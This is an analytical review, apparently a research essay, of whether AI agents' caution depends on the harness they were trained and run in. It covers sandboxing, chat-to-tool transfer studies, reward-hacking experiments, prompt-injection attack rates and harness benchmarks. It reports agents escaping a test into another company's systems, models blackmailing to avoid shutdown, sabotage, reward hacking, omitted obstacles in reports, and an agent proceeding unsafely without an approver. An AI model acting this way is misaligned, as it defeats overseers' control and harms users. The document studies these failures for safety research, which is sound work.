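Training environments have become more closed since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing, and its monitoring of its Astra model now covers training runs and alerts staff who can stop them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting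 off their internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, puts containing models in sandboxes first among its defences.

These measures protect outsiders during training, and the case for them is strong after the July break-in. Whether they also shape the model's caution depends on whether they affect its reward. An alert to an engineer teaches the model nothing unless stopping the run lowers its reward. A closed network does change the model's training, because attempts to contact outside systems fail. In the earlier inequality, *g*, the chance that the harness stops the harm, moves close to 1 for anything involving the internet, so training includes little of what would happen at *g* = 0.

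OpenAI's penalty for unauthorised actions should work against this if it applies to attempts as well as damage. It would then serve the same purpose as the extra reward term that taught Yang and colleagues' robot to avoid needing its filter. OpenAI has not made public how consistently it applies the penalty or in which environments.

### Claude and Cursor

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the current Claude models, lists assessments of agentic safety, exploiting flaws in scoring, the ability to sabotage, and awareness of being tested. These assessments test a finished model, so even good results on all of them would not identify the harness in which the model learned to behave well. Finding out whether Claude's caution depends on Claude Code would require knowing how often its training tasks included approval prompts, which permission modes they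 used, and what happened when the model asked a question. Anthropic's experiments with adding tool definitions to safety training are more direct evidence, since they change one feature of the training itself.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has described training inside its own product more plainly. In its 2025 announcement of Composer, a coding model, the company said it wanted the model to be able to call any tool in Cursor's agent harness during reinforcement learning. It ran hundreds of thousands of sandboxed coding environments at once, on infrastructure adapted from the service that runs its customers' agents in the cloud. Composer's training harness was therefore native in nearly the strictest sense.

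Training on the real tools teaches the model how they actually behave. But because the tool names and the isolation stay the same throughout, the model can more easily come to tie its caution to particular tools, to believe that anything it can reach is permitted, or to believe that damage doesn't count. It is unclear whether Composer acquired any of these dependencies, because Cursor may have varied the conditions or penalised risky commands, and a description of infrastructure would not show this.

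### Rules meant to hold in any harness

Developers also write down how a model should behave wherever it runs. Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and is used in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, or that a safeguard or boundary does not apply. Claude should consider what would be at stake if the situation were real, and lean towards caution.

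If training instilled this rule, it would counter the belief that consequences are unreal and give the model a reason to treat an out-of-scope password as off limits even when nothing blocks access to it. It would also protect the photographs when the harness wrongly describes a folder as disposable, if something in the folder gave the model reason to doubt this. The rule would help less if the model had no doubt, because the model has to recognise that it is drawing a conclusion about its surroundings before it can treat that conclusion with care.

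OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI says it taught Astra to understand the document through many varied examples and lessons in what common sense looks like for an agent, aiming for "judgment that generalizes to new situations". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the latest version with the previous one. The latest version is based on five values, including being faithful to human intent, minimising harm and acting with care. A model should seek clarification where needed, offer safer alternatives, and check with the user when it expects they might not endorse the request on reflection. thezvi describes these as rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character.

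The update also moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level, where only the Model Spec itself can give instructions, to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. thezvi regrets the change but reports an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. It may matter more for an agent running alone. The "user" may then be a script written months earlier, and if it includes an instruction to ignore side effects, that instruction would remain in force with nobody present to reconsider it. Similarly, the advice to check with the user works only if somebody answers.

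OpenAI's recent releases show that models may not reliably follow written rules. Although its Model Spec had long been in place, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because, Bloomberg reports, the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. In system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that the two GPT-6.2 models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Someone who leaves an agent unattended may learn about an obstacle only from the agent's report.

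OpenAI's tests also cover only some of the harnesses in which people run its models. *How we measure alignment*, written after the GPT-6.2 release, describes widening that coverage as an active focus. The same article reports that models which often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. It suggests that part of the gap comes from what the model thinks the test is for. A model that thinks an obstacle is part of the exercise might push past it but stop at the same obstacle in real work, in which case the 19% and 64% from the warnings test could overstate the problem. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use.

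## Training experiments on whether safety learned in chat carries over to tool use

Developers' scores for finished models rarely show which part of the training made a model careful, so researchers have to train copies of one model in different ways and compare them. Most published comparisons concern the move from chat, where a model only writes answers, to tool use, where it acts. This change came up first because companies trained their early assistants for conversation and later gave the same kind of model tools.

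Moving a model from chat to tool use is somewhat like removing a safeguard. In a chat, nothing happens until a person reads the answer and acts on it, much as if every action needed approval. Tool use removes that check. It also changes the model's output from prose to structured calls, and brings longer tasks and results that the model has to interpret. Moving a model from Codex to Claude Code changes less, because the model still makes tool calls, only with different tool names, instructions and safeguards. So if caution fails to carry over from chat to tools, it may still carry over between two harnesses. Even if it does carry over to tools, that would not show that it carries over between harnesses, because a model trained only in chat never had a sandbox or an approver's refusals to rely on.

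### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Several 2026 studies measured the gap between what finished models refuse in text and what they do with tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models and found cases in all of them where the model refused a harmful request in text while carrying it out with a tool call. Even when the instructions stressed safety, 219 such cases remained. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu (2026) gave two models the rules of a simulated payments system. Both models always followed the rules when they could only write text, but broke them in up to 85% of cases when they had tools to carry out the transactions.

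Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether a model that refuses a request in chat also avoids unsafe actions when it has tools. They wrote matched versions of each request, with and without tools, set in finance, healthcare, education and law. A program then checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as leaving out a required approval ticket or filling the field with a phrase like `skip_approval`. They tested five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Of the harmful requests that Qwen3-14B refused in chat, 52% led to a forbidden tool call when it had tools. The figure was 23% for Llama-3.1-70B and 10% for Command R. Command R's figure is low partly because it made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

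The versions with tools also named particular tools in the request, so the wording changed along with the setting. Some of the gap may arise because these requests sound more like routine office work. Adding explicit safety rules cut the figure from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

Gupta and colleagues also examined a pattern of activity inside the models that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and is associated with refusal. This activity was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present, and in all five, weaker activity predicted an unsafe call. When the researchers restored the activity to its level in chat, between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls disappeared, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped making a call. Chat refusal and caution with tools therefore seem to share some but not all of their mechanisms.

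### Anthropic's experiments on Claude

Unlike the studies above, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) changed how models were trained, in a series of experiments at Anthropic. The experiments started from a known failure in honeypot evaluations, which offer a model a harmful way to reach its goal and record whether the model takes it. In these evaluations, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

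When Anthropic trained Claude 4, almost all of its safety training consisted of chats without tools. The researchers considered whether some other part of training had rewarded the bad behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Where that training gave little guidance, the model fell back on the general text it was first trained on, including a good deal of science fiction about rogue AI. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that when the company ran a scaled-down version of its usual safety training on a small model, the share of runs in which the model took the harmful option fell only slightly and levelled off early.

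The name a harness gives the model may also affect its behavior. In a test involving sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model was no longer acting as the character that safety training had shaped. A company that builds a product on Claude may well give it another name in the instructions.

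The researchers then trained Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples and measured its average misalignment across three honeypots: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas much like the test, in which the model declines the harmful option | 30 million | 15% |
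| Similar dilemmas, with replies that reason about values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15% result is surprising because all of the roughly 10,000 training examples showed an assistant refusing a temptation very similar to the one in the test. The model learned little from copying the right action. To get better replies, the researchers generated them with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave the final decision to people. They deleted these instructions before training so that the model learned to reason this way without being told to.

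In the advice chats, the user had the ethical problem and the model only talked about it, so the model itself faced no temptation. Training on these chats still matched the result of training on a test-like set 28 times as large. It also carried over better, with the model trained on advice doing best overall on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. Training on test-like dilemmas lowered the honeypot scores without a matching improvement elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

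This is the best available evidence that safety learned in chat can carry over to tool use, and one of the checks strengthens it. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the company's constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped that rewriting but still trained on chats in which users asked for advice, misalignment was 19% instead of about 1%, so the content of the replies made most of the difference. That supports the optimistic view that a model which has learned the reasons for caution can apply them in situations it hasn't trained on.

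However, the honeypots test for flagrant wrongdoing. A model that would never blackmail anyone could still run `rm -rf scans` without looking inside the directory first. Avoiding that mistake takes a habit of checking, and advice about ethical dilemmas may not teach that habit.

The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. When they then applied reinforcement learning to small models, the ones that started out better aligned stayed better aligned than the others. But that reinforcement learning used environments aimed at harmlessness, so the researchers did not test whether the benefit survives long training on coding tasks that reward finishing the job, where reliance on a harness would be most likely to develop.

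### Tools that the model never needed

One experiment in the series changed the setting of the safety training. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on Sonnet 4's base model, using several mixtures of environments. In the plain ones, a user made a harmful request or tried to trick the model into helping, and the model had few or no standing instructions. The altered ones kept the user's message but added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions, some of which described a situation where helping might seem acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always present in the conversation.

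Mixing in the altered environments made the model improve faster on the honeypots. The post's introduction says this "substantially reduced" misalignment, but its results section calls the gain "small but significant", which is the safer description.

The gain suggests that some of the caution learned in plain chats depended on how a chat looks, since a list of unused tools should otherwise have made no difference. The gain was small, perhaps because little of the caution depended on format, or perhaps because a list of unused tools is a poor substitute for practice at using them. The researchers changed the tools and the instructions together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also had no approval prompts, sandboxes or unattended runs, so it doesn't show whether caution depends on those.

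Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on small and mid-sized Claude models and acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale, although Anthropic has applied them to every production model since Opus 4.5. They also say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and that other companies might get different results with other base models. No one appears to have published an independent replication.

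Their tests also cover a limited set of situations. Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5 had been trained on similar dilemmas. Anthropic has since published case studies of other failures it found by exploring simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

### When the bad habit came from coding tasks

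Claude 4's problem was mostly a lack of relevant training. A harder case is when training in one setting has taught a model to misbehave and the developer tries to correct it in another. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this in a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline at Anthropic. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and follows up that work.

The models in that experiment had learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring to earn a reward without doing the task properly. This made them misbehave more widely. The researchers then gave them standard safety training on chat-like prompts, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases the reward on people's judgments of the replies. They tested the models on chat-like questions, scenarios that required action, and realistic interactions in Claude Code.

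Misalignment fell to zero on the chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some of the agentic tests. Someone who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

Inoculation prompting was the most effective fix that Dubiński and colleagues describe. The training instructions permitted reward hacking, so that hacking no longer implied bad character. This cut the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude. In a less effective variant, the researchers rewrote the instructions in finished episodes to permit hacking, then trained a model on the result. Misalignment persisted, again mainly in agentic tests.

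Dubiński and colleagues reproduced the basic pattern on a small scale. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then trained it on 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. Afterward it looked well behaved on the standard questions. When the instructions asked it to format its answer as a Python string, as a programming task might, it gave misaligned answers ten times as often as on the standard questions, though still only 0.41% of the time.

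The effect was much larger when they mixed good and bad examples in one round of training. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time when asked ordinary questions and 22.3% of the time with the Python formatting. A non-technical cue also worked. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, the model gave harmful answers to questions about fishing trips or the maritime industry, but not to the ordinary versions of the same questions.

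They also examined why inoculation had worked better at Anthropic than in their own experiments, where the training instructions could themselves trigger misalignment. Training GPT-4.1 on replies it had produced itself, as reinforcement learning does, reduced the misalignment that the original instructions triggered from 21.6% to 11.6%. In another model, adding written reasoning to the training examples helped more. Neither change eliminated the effect.

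These follow-up experiments used supervised training, and the models only answered questions, so they do not test tool use. The researchers also taught the misbehaviour with deliberately bad examples, whereas a model could come to depend on an approval prompt through ordinary training tasks. Still, the results show that chat training can suppress a behaviour in settings that resemble chat and leave it in place in settings that resemble the one where the model learned it. A harness's standing instructions and tool descriptions give the model many cues about which setting it is in.

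The reward hacking result doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of the advice chats, because the two experiments started from different models and used different kinds of chat. Sonnet 4 did not have extensive reward hacking to unlearn, and the advice chats gave reasons, whereas ordinary safety training mostly rewards acceptable replies. Nobody seems to have tried the advice chats on a model that had already learned to cheat in coding tasks. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

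### Open-weight models

The closest experiment outside a large company is by Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They trained seven open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests in plain text. The training data contained 80 harmful requests, 80 harmless ones and no tool calls. They then gave each model a harmful request, the address of a web page that would help fulfil it, and a tool for fetching web pages, and recorded whether the model called the tool.

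| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call, before training | Effect of the chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | Down 19.6 points |
| Hermes-3 | 84.5% | Down 54.8 points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | Down 61.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | Fell, but calls on harmless requests fell too, to 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | Broken output that repeated tool-call markers |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | Stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests |
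| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | Stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests |

In the first three models, refusal learned in text clearly affected the decision to act, and these models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. But Llama-3.1-8B also still called the tool for about half of the harmful ones. The results for the other four models are inconclusive, because a model that has stopped using tools, or can't use them properly, makes fewer harmful calls whatever it has learned about harm. Nawal and colleagues used one training recipe and one random seed per model, and they treat the result as a pilot.

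Their tool could also only read a page, so any harm came from the model's answer, not the call itself. Mistral-7B rarely fetched the page, but 64.5% of the answers it gave without fetching were harmful. Counting only forbidden calls would have made it look like the safest of the seven.

*ToolHazard* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B safety training directly on tool use, in simulated environments where attackers tried to hijack the agent. It then tested the models in separate environments with different tools and on AgentDojo, an independent test of such attacks. The models became safer and more useful in both settings. Doing nothing earned no credit in training, because an idle agent failed its task.

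*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on 18,749 examples that mixed refusals with harmless tool use. The model scored high on three safety tests but became much less useful.

Sha and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), used reinforcement learning in sandboxed environments to train an agent to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones, and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. A natural next step would be to remove the user, or the agent's means of asking, and test how the agent handles a sensitive action.

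### Training in one harness and testing in another

Researchers have begun to run this kind of comparison for ability. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-30B on the same tasks with the same recipe, one only in a harness called ZeroClaw and the other in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed on the first attempt.

| Training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
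|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in ZeroClaw alone improved results in every harness tested, but the gain in Codex was only 4.6 points, less than a quarter of the 20.3 points gained by the copy that had also trained there. In *Harness-S* (2026), a smaller model's gains also carried over to Claude Code and OpenClaw, although it scored lower there than in its training harness. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training across many harnesses strengthened skills such as handling the interface and recovering from errors. It also tested its models in harnesses not used in training.

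All three studies measured how well agents complete tasks. No published study appears to have trained a safety disposition in one harness and tested it in another. *SafeEvolve* (2026) tested transfer between models instead. It refined a harness's safety instructions and stored skills using one model, then gave them to other models without further training. The instructions and skills helped, but how much depended on the model, and they sometimes reduced usefulness.

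The missing experiment could build on the OpenForgeRL design. Researchers would train four copies of one open-weight model on the same tasks, some of which would offer a quick but destructive shortcut, such as deleting `scans`. The first copy would always have a competent approver. The second would have an approver in only half of its tasks and would always be told accurately whether anyone was checking. The third would never have an approver. The fourth would be trained for ability alone, with no penalty for damage, to show how much caution the model started with.

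Each copy would then face the same dangerous choices in its own harness, in a different harness with an equally good approver, and in that second harness with no approver and a truthful statement that nobody would review its actions. If the copy that always had an approver became careless when only the tool names and instructions changed, its caution depended on the format. If it became careless only when the approver was removed, it had been relying on the approver's judgment. The copy with mixed training should adjust its caution to whether anyone would review its actions.

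The researchers should count the harmful commands a model proposes as well as those that go through, since the approver would otherwise hide the difference. An agent that gets lost early may also look safe because it never reaches the dangerous step. This is a particular concern for the ZeroClaw-only model, which completed 46.0% of tasks in ZeroClaw but 16.8% in Codex. Resampling, which restarts a model from a point in a recorded run, would solve this by starting every copy just before the decision. Several random seeds per copy would show whether the careless models all share one defect or differ by chance.

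Even a clear result would not necessarily hold for the largest commercial models. A 30-billion-parameter model has learned less than they have about backups and lost work, so its caution may be less likely to carry over from one harness to another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor could run the same comparison on their own models.

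## Tests of the same model in different harnesses

Until someone trains copies of one model in different harnesses, the nearest substitute is to run a finished model on the same tasks in several harnesses and compare how often harm results. If the rate of harm stays the same, the model's caution probably doesn't depend much on the harness. A change in the rate could have several explanations, because switching harnesses changes the instructions, tools and enforcement all at once.

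In the deletion example, *p* was the chance that the model issues a harmful command and *q* the chance that the harness carries it out. Moving the model to another harness can change both, but only a change in *p* is evidence about the model's disposition. Even *p* can change for reasons unrelated to caution, such as how much the harness lets the model reason before it acts.

Harnesses also differ in ways that researchers can't easily hold constant. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security* describes a test in which the cybersecurity firm Lasso Security kept the model, instructions and targets the same and changed only the harness. One harness, the open-source deepagents, added 7,041 characters of its own after the user's instructions. The other, Anthropic's closed-source Claude Agent SDK, put most of its guidance into tool descriptions totaling 28,595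 characters.

Lasso ran five models in both harnesses on 20 missions, five times each, for 1,000 runs in total. The average success rate was almost the same in both harnesses, but individual models' rates differed widely between them. Kimi K2.6 succeeded 22 times in deepagents and once in the Claude Agent SDK, mainly because translating between the two companies' message formats cut its average run from 14.3 turns to 1.0.

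The agents in this test had instructions to attack simulated applications by making them leak secrets or produce harmful content, so a low score reflects a failed attack and has little to do with caution. Still, the study shows that a faulty connection between model and harness can look like good behaviour, and that an average can hide large differences between models.

### Attacks hidden in ordinary work

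In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested models against attacks. In each of their 128 cases, a user makes a harmless request over three messages, and material the agent handles along the way, such as a web page or a settings file, contains an attacker's instruction. All runs took place in sandboxes with simulated services. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the attacker achieved their aim.

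Four models ran in the Nanobot, Hermes and OpenClaw harnesses. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran only in OpenClaw, for a total of 14 pairings of model and harness. The table gives the attack success rates for the four models that ran in all three.

| Model | Nanobot | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 12.6% | 23.8% | 54.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 26.8% | 14.8% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.3% | 65.4% | 54.0% |
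| Kimi K2.6 | 55.2% | 65.6% | 80.9% |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. The model completed the user's task in over 92% of runs in every harness, so failure to do the tasks doesn't explain why it was safer in Nanobot. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot, but in OpenClaw it was much less safe than MiniMax M3. Kimi K2.6 was the worst or tied for worst in all three harnesses.

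Recognising a risk often did not prevent the harm. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 identified a concrete risk in 92.2% of runs and the attack succeeded in 54.7%, so both happened in at least 46.9% of runs. Identifying a risk counted at any point in the run, so the model may sometimes have done so after the damage. Across the 12 pairings in the table, models that identified risks more often tended to suffer fewer successful attacks. However, GLM-5.2 identified risks in only 61.9% of runs in Hermes, and attacks still succeeded less often there than in OpenClaw.

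Bai and colleagues suggest that the harnesses differ in how they present where text came from and who authorised it. In one case, GLM-5.2 released newly changed passwords in OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request in Nanobot. They note that individual runs don't prove a cause. The attack success rate also depends on both what the model attempted and what the harness allowed, so a harness that blocked more actions would improve a model's score without making the model more careful. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, scored the runs and agreed with automatic checks on attack success in 89.7% of a sample of 360, so scoring errors could affect small differences but are unlikely to explain GLM-5.2's 42-point gap.

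A harness can also make harm more likely by making runs longer. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues checked every step of an agent's work on 210 tasks in ten harness configurations. Violations accumulated as runs got longer, and completing the task was a poor guide to whether the agent had stayed within its limits. A model that is equally careful at every step will commit more violations in a harness that makes it take more steps.

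### Chemistry agents and the bare model

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* measures how adding a harness affects a model's responses to harmful requests. The researchers sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both alone and in five harnesses built for scientific work. Some requests were plain, and others came from an automated attacker that reworded them based on the model's replies. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

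| Harness | GPT-5.2, plain requests | GPT-6 Luna, plain requests | GPT-5.5, adaptive attack | GPT-6 Luna, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 2% | 60% | 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 4% | 60% | 26% |
| Biomni | 24% | 4% | 56% | 28% |
| STELLA | 2% | 2% | 54% | 30% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 4% | 38% | 8% |

The effect depended on both the model and the harness. With plain requests, DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 72%, while STELLA left it unchanged and improved the model's score on a set of difficult science questions. GPT-6 Luna, the newest of the four models, gave almost no harmful answers to plain requests in any harness. Some harnesses lowered the risk. Under the adaptive attack, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 56% of requests when used alone and 36% in CACTUS.

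The adaptive attack gives the clearest evidence that a refusal the bare model learned can fail inside a harness. Each of the five harnesses raised GPT-5.5's rate from 2% to at least 38%. The researchers ran this attack only once per request, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increases are too large to be mostly noise.

A low rate of harmful answers doesn't always mean that the model was cautious. GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46% of plain requests when used alone but only 8.7% in DrugAgent, yet its harmful answers remained rare. Many of the other replies may have been too poor to count as harmful. The study shows that a harness can weaken refusal, but the model only wrote answers in all these tests, so they don't test whether it would check a folder before deleting it.

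### A large study that found little effect

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) presents the strongest evidence that harnesses matter little. Gringras tested six leading models directly and in three scaffolds (the software around a model), collecting 60,112 scored results. He registered the main plan before running the experiment and decided in advance to treat a scaffold as equivalent to direct use if the results were within 2 percentage points of each other.

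Two of the three scaffolds fell within that margin. ReAct, in which the model alternates reasoning with actions, lowered measured safety by 0.8 points on average, and so did a scaffold with several cooperating agents. The third, map-reduce, splits a question among several copies of the model and merges their answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

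Much of the map-reduce effect seems to come from how the test was presented. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies of the model answered it as an open question. Changing the format without any scaffold moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on several benchmarks. Gringras also found that detecting refusals by keyword search would have made four of his five exploratory findings wrong or overstated. Studies that find large harness effects could have similar problems, especially when another model does the scoring.

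Models also differ in ways the averages don't show. On the same questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. Gringras concludes that developers should test each configuration separately.

Even so, the result is evidence against any general claim that putting a model in a harness makes it less safe, and the study's size and registered plan strengthen that evidence. But its benchmarks provide little evidence about risky actions. They measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether the model refuses harmless requests, all by scoring its answers to questions. The model has no files it could lose and nobody to ask for approval. Gringras limits his conclusions to these substitute measures of safety.

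Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, explain why a model that answers a questionnaire well may not behave well as an agent. A questionnaire gives the model a short description of the important facts and a few possible answers. An agent may have to work out the same facts from many emails, chats and files, and it can act in many ways that a questionnaire wouldn't list. They accept that the evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

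The 0.5% figure also depends on which scaffolds and tests Gringras chose. In a similar calculation using the published averages for the 12 model-harness pairings in the *HarnessRisk* table, the model accounts for about two-thirds of the variation, the harness for just under a fifth, and the particular combination of the two for the rest. The two calculations aren't directly comparable, since averaging over hundreds of runs removes most of the random variation. But on tasks that involve actions, the harness had an effect too large to ignore, though smaller than the model's.

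### Coding agents with the safeguards off

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V³AST-Bench*, avoided much of the scoring problem by having programs check what the agents had done. Their 212 tasks involve realistic software work with a built-in danger, such as a request or document that would lead the agent to leak data, delete protected files or weaken a security setting. Each task has a harmless twin that requires similar work. A task counts towards an agent's safety score only if the agent completed the twin in all four attempts, so an incompetent agent gets no credit for avoiding harm.

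The study covered 11 models in five harnesses, in 51 combinations. The table shows the share of tasks on which an agent caused harm in at least one of four attempts. Across all its harnesses, Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm on 25.4% of tasks by this measure and in 19.1% of individual attempts.

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 89.4% | 94.4% |
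| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 70.4% | Not run | 66.5% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | Not run | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2% | Not run | 52.8% | 50.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | Not run | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |

Feng and colleagues turned off approvals in Claude Code and Codex, along with Codex's own sandbox, and ran everything inside disposable containers. The other harnesses ran commands without requiring approval. Because *q* was close to 1 in all five harnesses, the differences between them should come mainly from what the models tried to do.

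Feng and colleagues found that stronger models depended more on the harness than weaker ones, based on the three harnesses that every model ran in: Mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. This may be partly because a weak model such as Qwen3.5-4B causes harm on nearly every task, which leaves little room for the harness to matter. Strong models also varied in how much they depended on the harness. GLM-5.3's harm rate was nearly 49 points higher in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were all within about 7 points of each other.

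Codex's instructions may explain some of GLM-5.3's result. They tell the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request, and Mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no such guidance. Feng and colleagues describe a Codex run in which the user asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to publish a release with a setting that would let anyone download internal support files. The model recognised the danger and considered pausing. It then noticed that the harness's approval policy was "never" and reasoned that "stopping to ask for confirmation isn't really an option". It published the release and recommended a security review only in its final report.

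Kimi K3 should have been more careful without an approver, but in this run it treated the lack of one as a reason to proceed. In another run with the same instructions, it decided that working autonomously didn't mean ignoring safety, and it stopped. Codex is another company's harness, so the model probably misread its instructions, and there is no sign that it had come to rely on approvals in training. Across all tasks, Kimi K3 did only slightly worse in Codex (43.6%) than in the other harnesses (36.5% to 39.6%).

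The harness provided no sandbox, so the agents sometimes had to build their own. In one task, an agent suspected that a program was malicious and tested it on copied files in a temporary folder, which it called a sandbox. The folder didn't restrict where the program could write, and the program put ten junk files into the real project. In the same task, Qwen3.8-Max also recognised the risk, but it confined the program to a separate part of the file system, and the junk files stayed there.

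Feng and colleagues add that agents may rush to finish or become overcautious if they suspect a test. Tests that vary how real the environment seems address this possibility more directly.

### Models in their own developers' harnesses

Few of these comparisons include a model's native harness. Bai and colleagues' study, the chemistry study and Gringras's study do not. Lasso's ten pairings include Claude Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, but only as an attacker. *HarnessSafe* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, but compared it with pairings that also changed the model, such as Kimi K3 in Hermes Agent. Only *V³AST-Bench* and a study of software installation ran the same model in its developer's harness and in others. In both, it is plausible but unconfirmed that the developer trained the model in the harness it sells.

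In *V³AST-Bench*, models had no consistent advantage in their developers' harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 did best in Claude Code, by 3 to 8 points. Its lead over OpenCode comes mainly from having more eligible tasks in Claude Code, where it caused harm on about 41 of 195 tasks, compared with about 42 of 177 in OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better in OpenCode than in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worst in Codex, by 2 to 7 points.

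Differences in settings could also explain gaps this small. Codex set GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort to low, while OpenCode set it to medium. In a separate test in Mini-SWE-agent, Opus 4.8's rate of harm per run fell from 27% to 23% when it was allowed to reason more, although another setting changed at the same time. Changing the model version made much more difference than changing the harness. In Claude Code, the rate fell from 52.8% for Opus 4.6 to 20.9% for Opus 4.8.

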